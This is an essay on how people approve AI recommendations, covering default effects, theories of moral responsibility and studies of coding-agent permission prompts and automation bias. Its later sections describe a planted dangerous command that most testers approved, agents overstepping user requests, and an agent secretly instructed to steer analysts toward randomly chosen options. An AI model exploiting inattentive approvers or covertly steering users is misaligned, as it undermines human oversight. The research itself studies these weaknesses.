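# Approving what an AI recommends: defaults and moral responsibility

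## What it means to approve a default

An approver is a person whose confirmation or silence lets an AI system's recommendation take effect. The role is now common. Programmers approve the commands that coding agents propose to run, and doctors who work for insurers approve refusals to pay. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists "approver" among five roles for users of AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The approver sits between the consultant, who gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads the work, and the observer, who can only monitor. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the same five levels. In this scheme, the agent contacts the approver only when a specified risk requires approval.

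The proposal an approver sees is usually also the default, meaning the option that the software has already selected or that takes effect if the person does nothing. Psychologists have measured how defaults affect decisions, and philosophers and lawyers have long argued about what people are responsible for. Both literatures are relevant to whether accepting a default is the same act as choosing that option unprompted.

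### One denial, four screens

A reviewer at a health insurer might handle 120 claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each. One claim is for a scan that the patient's own doctor ordered. An AI system compares the claim with the insurer's coverage rules and proposes to deny payment. The insurer then sends the patient a denial letter.

The pace is realistic. In 2024, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on EviCore, a company that insurers hire to make such decisions. A supervisor there required one physician to decide at least 15 cases an hour, which comes to the same four minutes a case. EviCore's algorithm could approve a request by itself, but only a doctor could issue a final denial. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna worked far faster. They signed off denials that an algorithm had flagged, in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds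 on each case. At that speed, the 120 claims would take less than two and a half minutes. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

The reviewer's software could present the scan in at least four ways.

In an open choice, the screen shows the patient's file and two empty boxes, "pay" and "deny", with no recommendation. The reviewer reads the file, ticks a box and submits the decision.

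An unselected recommendation adds one line to the screen, "the system recommends denial", perhaps with its reasons. Both boxes stay empty, so the reviewer must still pick one. This screen and the open choice are both forms of mandated choice, in which the case stays undecided until the reviewer chooses.

An active default is a pre-selected option that takes effect only when the person confirms it. Here the recommendation appears with the "deny" box already ticked and a confirm button underneath.

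A passive default is a pre-selected option that takes effect unless the person stops it. For example, a claim appears in a list of pending denials, with a note that the denial letter goes out at midnight.

| Screen | To deny | To pay | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open choice | Tick "deny" and submit | Tick "pay" and submit | The claim waits |
| Unselected recommendation | Tick "deny" and submit | Tick "pay" and submit | The claim waits |
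| Active default | Confirm | Tick "pay", then confirm | The claim waits |
| Passive default | Nothing | Stop the denial before midnight | The denial goes out |

The terms "active default" and "passive default" come from a laboratory experiment on generosity in Gärtner and Sandberg (2017), *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* Some writers use "default" only for what happens when a person does nothing. In that sense the confirm-button screen has no default, because an idle reviewer denies nothing. Gärtner and Sandberg's broader usage suits AI approvals better, since the tick already makes denial the easier option. An organ donation law that registers people who never fill in a form sets a passive default, while an online shop that pre-selects the shipping terms and waits for the customer to press "I agree" sets an active one.

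In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers working on the remote control of undersea vehicles, ranked ten levels of automation, four of which closely match the four screens. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 4 it suggests one alternative, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Shneiderman (2020) reprints the scale in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* and objects that a single line from human to computer implies that more automation must mean less human control. The insurance example gives his objection some support. The AI does exactly the same analysis on the last three screens, and the reviewer has the formal power to pay on all four. The screens differ in how much work each answer takes and in what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond.

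The choice of screen belongs largely to the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system and sets the approver's task, time and incentives. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Similarly, the insurer could replace one screen with another overnight without changing the model. A deployer also controls which cases reach a person at all. Former EviCore employees told ProPublica that the company could move the score below which a request went to human review. A request that the algorithm gave a 90% chance of approval would pass automatically with the threshold at 75%, but would go to a clinician with the threshold at 95%. The former employees said that more reviews led to more denials. Cigna, which owns EviCore, replied that the algorithms only speed up approval of appropriate care.

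### Advice and rules

A recommendation is advice, which can be right or wrong and well or badly grounded. The reviewer can check it, weigh it against the file or ignore it, and ignoring it doesn't change the status of the claim. A default is a rule about what happens next. In this case, the denial goes out when the reviewer presses "confirm" or at midnight. The rule is neither true nor false, and it doesn't depend on a judgment about whether the patient needs the scan.

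A default and a recommendation can exist without each other. Software that pre-ticked "deny" on every second claim would set a default without recommending anything. A cautious insurer could display "the system recommends denial" beside a box already ticked "pay".

When a reviewer presses an "approve" button, they seem to agree with the AI's advice and also trigger the rule, but the log records a single event. The entry is the same whether the reviewer studied the file and found the AI's grounds sound or just wanted to clear the queue. Only the careful reviewer has endorsed the advice, which means approving it knowing what one is approving, and for reasons one holds and could state. A passive default leaves even less evidence, because the log is empty whether the reviewer agreed or never opened the claim.

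If staff cannot in practice depart from a recommendation, it works as a default even where every box on the screen starts empty. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated algorithms that insurers use in deciding on care for Medicare patients. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy told them that firms call the output suggestive but that it becomes "a hard-and-fast rule". His group acts for these patients, so he speaks for one side of the dispute.

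### Kinds of responsibility

"The reviewer is responsible for the denial" can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show the many senses of the word, which he sorted into four kinds. *Hart on Responsibility* lists these as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits Hart and the philosopher Joel Feinberg with showing how often writers on the subject had switched senses without noticing. It is easy to make the same mistake when arguing about approval, where five senses matter.

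A person is causally responsible for an outcome if they brought it about or helped to. A reviewer who ticks "deny" on an empty form and submits it is causally responsible for the letter that follows. Causing an outcome does not by itself make someone blameworthy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame.

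Blame is a response to a person who is morally responsible for something wrong. A reviewer who wants to go home early and therefore denies a scan that the file plainly supports deserves blame.

A person is answerable for a decision if they can properly be asked to give reasons for it. The patient who writes to the reviewer, "Why did you refuse my scan?", treats the reviewer as answerable, and a good answer may end the matter. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) illustrates the difference between answering and being to blame with a driver who damages a neighbour's parked car. The neighbour can demand an explanation at once. If the driver swerved to avoid a child, the explanation removes the blame, but the driver still had to give it. Gardner treats this ability to answer for oneself, by offering a justification or an excuse, as the basis of responsibility, and warns that most accounts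 focus too much on blame.

Legal liability is exposure to consequences the law imposes, such as a penalty or damages. People can be liable without being at fault. English law, for example, has made it an offence to let polluting matter enter controlled waters, even for someone who could not have known about it. The organisation can also be liable. The Hospitalist reported that two members of Cigna health plans sued the company over the batch denials.

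Reviewers feel responsible for a denial when they sense that it was theirs. One reviewer might lose sleep over a correct refusal, while another lets the midnight deadline pass and never thinks of the patient again. Gärtner and Sandberg suggest that people more easily forget or repress what they merely allowed than what they did. How responsible someone feels doesn't directly show how much blame they deserve, since a person can deserve a lot of blame and feel no guilt.

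### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually put two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the person could have affected the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the usual view, on which each condition is necessary and the two together are sufficient.

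*Legal and Moral Responsibility* illustrates the conditions of control and knowledge with a visitor who breaks a valuable vase. If a child running down the hall knocked the visitor into it, the visitor lacked control. If the owner had just put the vase behind the door that the visitor opened, the visitor lacked knowledge. Either way, the visitor helped cause the breakage but is not to blame. The paper gives two familiar reasons for requiring both conditions in criminal law. Punishment is a burden, and people should have a fair chance to avoid it through their choices. A conviction also expresses condemnation, which nobody deserves for an event they could neither prevent nor foresee. The point about condemnation applies to ordinary blame too, which is why a patient's anger at the reviewer seems misplaced if the software sent the letter after the reviewer had pressed "pay".

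Both conditions are open to dispute, and whether an approver meets them can depend on how they are interpreted. On one standard reading, a person has control if they could have done otherwise. The reviewer then seems to have control on all four screens, because "pay" is always available. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, instead require "guidance control", meaning that the process that produces the action must respond to reasons. A reviewer who would have pressed "confirm" whatever the file contained might have control in the first sense but lack guidance control.

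The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four things a person may need to be aware of to be blameworthy: the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. The reviewer would then need to be aware that the click refuses payment, that refusing a needed scan is a serious matter, that the patient may go without it, and that paying was possible. Some philosophers hold that the person must have such beliefs consciously in mind at the time, while others think it is enough to have them in the background. The disagreement matters by the ninety-seventh claim of the day, when the reviewer knows well what denials do to patients but may not be thinking about it.

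Ignorance does not always excuse a person. Most writers accept that someone whose ignorance results from their own earlier blameworthy failure, known as culpable ignorance, still bears at least some of the blame. A reviewer who had time to open the file but never did may be culpably ignorant. When reviewers have only 1.2 seconds per case, whoever set that pace may be partly responsible for the failure.

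### The question in two parts

A presentation at IBM in 1979 included a slide warning that "a computer can never be held accountable", and that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze explains this worry using the control and knowledge conditions. Perhaps nobody controls a decision that a system makes without human approval, and perhaps nobody knows enough to be responsible for an output that nobody could predict. Computer ethicists call the result a responsibility gap. Requiring a person to approve the system's decisions looks like an easy way to close the gap, because the patient can then ask the person who pressed the button for reasons.

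Whether it closes the gap depends on two questions. Does a reviewer who accepts the AI's denial cause it in the same way as a reviewer who ticks "deny" on an empty form? And is the first reviewer as responsible for the denial as the second?

Knowing whether a person did something doesn't settle whether they are responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023) describes a nurse who follows a hospital's guidelines and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, where she has a heart attack. The nurse made the decision, but if the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh traces the responsibility to the people who wrote them. With a passive default, a person may be responsible without having done anything. A reviewer who forgets the list and goes home has done nothing to send the midnight letter, at least in the everyday sense, but it was the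 reviewer's job to read that list.

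## How strongly defaults move decisions, and why

More people end up with an option when it is the default, which researchers call the default effect. They have measured it mainly in decisions people make about their own lives, such as how much to save for retirement. So their figures are only a rough guide to how a default would affect someone reviewing other people's insurance claims.

### Pensions and organ donation

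Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay into from their salary before tax, often with a matching payment from the employer. Traditionally, employees had to sign up to contribute. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a firm that began enrolling new employees automatically, with 3% of their salary going into the plan unless they chose otherwise. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, report that the share of new employees who contributed rose from about a third to 86%.

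Many of the new savers kept both the 3% rate and the investment fund that the firm had selected for them, a combination that few employees who joined before the change had chosen. The default also led fewer employees to save more than 3%. Econlib, an economics website, quotes Madrian and Shea on simulations in which automatic enrolment could, after only a few years, leave employees with less in total than a plan that made them decide for themselves.

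Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found a similar pattern in organ donation, in work first published in 2003. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not donors by default and another read that they were, and both could confirm or change that status with a mouse click. A third group had to choose without a default. Only 42% agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default.

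Agreement to donate was 82% when donation was the default and 79% when there was no default, a difference that was not statistically significant. Making non-donation the default cut agreement almost in half. A default can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on what people would have chosen without it.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent to organ donation across European countries. In the four countries where residents had to opt in, consent rates ranged from about 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. Where residents had to opt out, rates ranged from 86% in Sweden to almost 100% in Austria. The Dutch rate did not change even after the authorities sent more than 12 million letters, in a country of 15.8 million, asking people to register. Johnson and Goldstein suggest that the gap between countries was wider than in their experiment because people had to fill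 in forms, make phone calls or send letters to leave the default.

The national figures also count different things. The Danish figure counts people who signed up, while the Austrian one counts everyone who did not object, including people who never considered the question. The experiment tested an active default, because everyone had to at least confirm an answer, whereas the Austrian law sets a passive one.

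Drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between car insurance with a full right to sue after an accident and a cheaper policy that excluded claims for pain and suffering. New Jersey made the cheaper policy the default, and 79% of its drivers had it. Pennsylvania made the full right the default, and 70% of its drivers had that. In a psychology study that randomly assigned people one default or the other, 53% chose the full right when it was the default and 23% chose it when the cheaper policy was.

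### The average and the spread

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, drawn from the studies they could find up to May 2017 that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In the 38 datasets where people had two options, switching from opt-in to opt-out raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. At that average, if 40% of people would opt into something, about 67% would keep it if they had to opt out.

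This average is the difference between two opposite defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons between a default and a forced choice, where people must choose without a default. Their figure therefore does not estimate the effect of an insurer replacing an empty form with a pre-ticked "deny". In the organ donation experiment, the two defaults were 40 percentage points apart, but one was only 3 points from the forced choice, while the other was 37 points from it.

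The results also varied widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the reverse, with fewer people choosing the option when it was the default. The I² statistic was 98%, meaning that chance differences between samples could account for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold their environmental preferences more firmly. They found no reliable difference between laboratory and field studies, or between choices that mainly benefit the chooser and choices that mainly benefit others. The last finding is relevant to claims reviewers, whose decisions affect other people, but it does not make a donor or a shopper comparable to a professional with a daily quota.

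Even after the team accounted for every factor it recorded, I² was still 92%. Nobody could predict the effect of a particular approval screen from the average, and the team advises organisations to test a default before relying on it.

### Publication bias

An average of published studies will be too high if studies that find no effect go unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this by plotting each result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, so a lopsided plot suggests that some are missing. Their method indicated eight missing results, but these were large effects, and adding them raised the average to d = 0.80. A separate test found no significant lopsidedness. They warn that such checks are less reliable when results vary as much as these do.

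Later work on nudges gives more reason for caution. A nudge changes how options are presented but leaves people free to choose any of them, and a default is one kind. According to the research methods blog Data Colada, a 2022 meta-analysis of 447 nudge effects found an average effect of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data and found no evidence for an overall effect after correcting for missing studies. But PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022) quotes their remark that results varied in every area except finance, "which implies that some nudges might be effective".

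Data Colada objected that an average over such different interventions means little. In their reply, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation is an important issue. The debate has since spread to particular fields. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar negative conclusion in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, after their own correction for publication bias.

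Reanalyses that pool many kinds of nudge cannot settle how large the default effect is. Preregistered replications are more useful for deciding whether it exists, because the researchers commit to a plan before they see any data. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (*Defaults versus framing*, 2023) preregistered a replication of the organ donation experiment and obtained the original result. An earlier poster on the project (Chandrashekar and Hanne, *Default Effects and Framing Effects*, 2020) reports 1,920 people across the two samples, about twelve times the original number. A default effect in that setting is therefore well supported. The average of 0.68 is less secure than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval is calculated from the published studies without adjusting for possible bias in them.

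### From registration to donation

The consent figures for European countries differ by nearly 60 percentage points, but actual donation rates differ much less. Johnson and Goldstein compared donation rates from 1991 to 2001, adjusting for transplant facilities, education and religion. They estimated 14.1 deceased donors per million people in opt-in countries and 16.4 in opt-out countries, a difference of 16%. Hospitals often need the family's agreement as well, whatever the person's registered status. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one of many factors and stresses investment in the facilities that recover organs.

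Comparing countries such as Austria and Denmark can't fully separate the effect of their laws from the effects of their other differences. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, instead followed six countries that switched from opt-in to opt-out between 2000 and 2023: Slovakia, Argentina, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland. They compared the change in each country's donor rates with the change over the same years in 18 countries that kept opt-in. This design assumes that donor rates in the two groups would have changed similarly if no law had changed.

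Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people (7%), which was not statistically significant. Living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million (29%), which was significant. The total number of donors fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. This total is also misleading, because one deceased donor can supply two kidneys, while a kidney from a living donor tends to give the patient a longer and better life.

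The results varied widely between countries. Deceased donation rose by about five per million in Argentina and Wales and fell by about three in England. The estimated change in living donors was negative in all six countries, but the decline was clear only in England, the Netherlands and Scotland. Those three switched in 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Güntürkün and colleagues repeated the analysis without 2020 to 2023 and found the same direction of change. But that check uses only the three countries that had switched earlier, so the size of the decline remains uncertain.

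The team's explanation is that people under an opt-out law believe there are already enough organs. In one experiment, 1,721 people in Germany and Austria imagined living in a country with either an opt-in or an opt-out rule, where either 15% or 85% of people were registered donors. Under the opt-out rule, participants were less willing to donate an organ while alive to a friend or a stranger, though just as willing to donate to close family. The difference between the rules was significant only when 85% were registered. In a later experiment in Switzerland, giving people a more realistic account of what opt-out achieves weakened their belief that there were enough organs but hardly changed their willingness to donate.

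The belief is mistaken but understandable, because a high registration rate makes the problem look solved. A manager who sees a reviewer's approval on every denial might similarly conclude that the insurer is checking its decisions well enough. The organ donation experiments give a reason to doubt that the number of accepted defaults shows how much thought went into accepting them, though they did not test the manager's inference.

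### Why people stay with a default

Johnson and Goldstein offer three explanations for default effects, which Jachimowicz and colleagues call endorsement, ease and endowment. "Endorsement" here means that people think the organisation that set the default favours the pre-selected option. "Implied recommendation" is a clearer name, because "endorsement" can also mean a person's approval of something for their own reasons.

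In 2006, Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein tested the idea that a default implies a recommendation. They found that people who were willing to be organ donors were more likely to think that others should donate and that donation should be the default. A default therefore gives some information about the views of the person who chose it. In two further studies, on organ donation and retirement plans, participants inferred from the default what policymakers preferred and thought others should do. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a preregistered replication of all three studies with 602 Americans. Its participants saw a default of enrolling as more of a statement, and a default of not enrolling as closer to having no default at all.

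Following such a signal can be sensible. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that default effects are at least partly rational, because the people who set defaults tend to choose them in ways that convey useful information. Madrian and Shea likewise thought that some employees kept the 3% plan because they took it for investment advice. These employees had a reason to accept it, since the firm presumably knew more about pensions than they did.

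A reviewer who confirms a denial because the AI system is usually right has only a second-hand reason, though. The reviewer could defend trusting the system but could not tell the patient why this particular scan was unnecessary. The reason also depends on the default being meant as advice, and often it isn't. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes experiments by Margaret Neale and colleagues that contradicted researchers' assumption that people use defaults when they want to influence others. A pre-ticked box may reflect a programmer's convenience or the insurer's financial interest rather than anyone's judgment about what is best.

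People sometimes notice that a default implies a recommendation. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them. People offered a default can therefore still use some judgment, because they can ask who is recommending the option and why.

People also keep defaults because it saves effort, both the physical effort of tasks such as finding a form and a stamp and the mental effort of making up their minds. The mental effort can be considerable. When Virginia required people to state a choice about organ donation, more than 24% declined to give one. People may also check only whether a pre-selected option is good enough, instead of comparing the alternatives. A reviewer who only checks a pre-ticked "deny" for obvious errors has done less than one who asks whether the insurer should pay.

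Someone who accepts a default only to save effort may have no reason for choosing that option, and would have accepted the opposite one just as readily. Saving effort is a good reason when little is at stake, as with the colour of a folder. Johnson and Goldstein doubt that it can justify inaction over retirement savings, because too much money is at stake. The justification is even weaker for the reviewer, who saves their own effort while the patient is the one harmed by a wrong denial.

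Endowment is the sense that the default is already one's own, or at least the existing state of affairs, so that leaving it means giving something up. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. Johnson and Goldstein found that people associated becoming a donor with both satisfaction at helping others and unease about a body no longer intact. Someone who is a non-donor by default would gain that satisfaction by switching but lose the comfort of an intact body, and for someone who is a donor by default the gain and loss are reversed. In both cases the person gives more weight to the loss and keeps the default.

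People who keep a default because of loss aversion have thought about the choice and can sincerely explain it. But the default affected how they weighed the options, and with the opposite default they might have given an equally sincere explanation for the opposite choice. Expertise may not remove the problem. Johnson and Goldstein cite a study of lung cancer treatments in which physicians, like patients and students, changed their choices depending on whether they saw the same outcomes as death rates or survival rates. The study varied the wording rather than the default, but Johnson and Goldstein attribute both effects to loss aversion.

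Researchers know less about how much each explanation contributes. For the meta-analysis, two trained raters judged how strongly implied recommendation, ease and endowment probably played a part in each study. Default effects were larger where the raters saw more implied recommendation or endowment, though the result for endowment weakened under a stricter statistical method. Ease made no detectable difference.

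The ease of opting out may still matter. The ratings were rough, as Jachimowicz and colleagues acknowledge, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to leave the default. Governments and companies vary this a great deal. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. The organ donation experiment shows only that a default can have a large effect when leaving it takes a single click.

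The insurer's four screens combine these influences differently. The open choice involves none of them, and the unselected recommendation adds only the system's explicit advice. The active default also saves the reviewer a little effort and may make the claim feel already denied. The passive default saves the most effort. To find out why its reviewers accept denials, an insurer could show some of them the recommendation with the box pre-ticked and others the same recommendation with both boxes empty. If the second group paid many more claims, the system's advice alone could not explain the first group's denials.

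## How people approve AI recommendations in practice

Programmers who use coding agents approve or reject AI proposals many times a day, and the companies that sell the agents can count these decisions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows the next command in a permission prompt and waits for the user to approve or reject it. The prompt works much like the insurer's confirm button, except that rejecting a command interrupts the user's own work.

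Users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Three explanations for a high approval rate

Users might approve nearly all of the proposals because the proposals are good, in which case approving them is correct. They might also pay less attention as they see more prompts, or read a proposal, find it convincing and give up the view they had before.

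An approval rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect approver refuses those 30 and approves the other 970. An approver who never reads the prompts but refuses 3% of them at random also approves 970, including about 29 of the dangerous ones. The refusal rate is the share of bad proposals times the rate at which people refuse them, plus the share of good proposals times the rate at which people refuse those. A log of approvals gives only the total, and working out the two parts requires knowing which proposals were bad.

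The figure for plans shows that Claude Code's users don't approve everything. It is weaker evidence that they read plans more carefully than commands, because the plans may have been worse, and users may reject a plan as a way of asking for changes. They may also see plans as more theirs to decide. Anthropic's research on how people use Claude Code describes a division of labour in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it, which is usually what a command concerns.

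The 97% figure also excludes permission people gave in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let at least some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without an approval prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how often people refuse a bad proposal. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

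Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The quality of the advice cannot explain these approvals, since the command was plainly bad. The drop over the session fits fading attention, but about five in six testers approved the command even early on, when they had had little time to tire. Some may have brought a habit of clicking through from their ordinary work, and that habit could come from getting good advice there. Someone who has seen hundreds of harmless commands has a reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

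The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people may approve things in a test that they would refuse at work, so the 13.6% could understate how careful developers are with their own projects. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points and do not track anyone's attention over time. Long sessions may also have differed from short ones in other ways. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts, by default, with an automatic check. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

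The test also helps to interpret the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse. If these users refused only dangerous commands, and caught them no more often than the testers did, more than a fifth of all commands would have to be dangerous. Anthropic thinks that most commands are safe and routine, so most refusals probably have other reasons, such as the agent heading in the wrong direction.

A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports that reading. When asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, while only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

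### What developers report about their own attention

Wu and colleagues also asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review. They found that 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because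 heavy users might both hear of more problems and click through more prompts.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. However, the survey relied on volunteers' reports of their own behavior and cannot show that reading diffs makes anyone more careful.

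Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

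But 76.6% said that they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. Rationing attention this way is sensible if they can recognise the requests that need it, but a dangerous command among fifty dull ones is hard to recognise without reading them all.

Reading a request before approving it may not be enough to judge it either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems that agents caused with people's files and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. All the reports describe problems, so they can't show how often approval fails, but they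 do show that an attentive user can lack the information needed to recognise a request they should refuse.

Fewer approval prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

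The group with rules saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but its rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Fatigue alone is a poor explanation for these approvals. Some participants may have welcomed actions that went beyond their request. The two designs also differed in more than the number of prompts, so Yan's experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

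### Automation bias before AI agents

Psychologists have studied similar failures for decades as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence against it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced an engine fire in a simulator. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made that mistake.

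Jovchevski and colleagues separate a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow the advice without looking at readily available evidence, as when a claims reviewer never opens the file. In the strong form, they see contrary evidence but follow the advice anyway because they trust the system more, as when a reviewer reads the doctor's letter and still defers to the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors that an unreasonable workload makes unavoidable, so the errors of a doctor who has 1.2 seconds for each denial would not count as automation bias.

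Expertise gives uneven protection against wrong recommendations. In a study of mammogram readings that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate. Some people make the opposite error and reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

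The cockpit experiment and the planted command both involved bad advice, so the researchers could count errors. In much professional work, researchers can't count errors this way, because competent people can defend more than one answer.

### Advice decided by a coin flip

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for farmers. The analysts specialised in causal inference, which means estimating the effects of a policy or treatment from data. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative whether to extend the programme to all its farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4% but had not said how to measure productivity.

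The analysts therefore had to make four decisions before they reached a recommendation (Turner 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). They had to choose whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to compare changes over time or levels of productivity adjusted for other differences between farms. They also had to decide whether to estimate the effect on the enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and whether to weight every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change their answer to the board.

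For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the strongest honest case for that option, without inventing or concealing data, and to change position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

Randomly assigning an agent's recommendations can reveal its influence even when neither answer is wrong. An analyst who measures the harvest per hectare after an agent recommends it may have been planning to do so anyway. But if a coin flip decides what the agent recommends, the recommendation is unrelated to what the analyst already thinks. Even if all 50 analysts had privately preferred hectares, they would have matched the recommendation only about half the time without the agent's influence. Apart from chance, any agreement well above 50% must therefore come from that influence.

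The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues also calculated that people were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when their agent favoured the alternative. The two figures are consistent, since 86% choosing an option with the agent for it and 14% with the agent against it would give a gap of 72 points.

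The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), reports that the paper's 72-point effect had a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83, so the effect is large even at the low end. It also reports that the analysts followed the agent most often on how to measure productivity (92% of choices) and least often on which farms to cover (81%).

Analysts often abandoned a preference they had already stated when the agent disagreed with it. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and in 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan, then accepted the agent's objections with a one-line reply.

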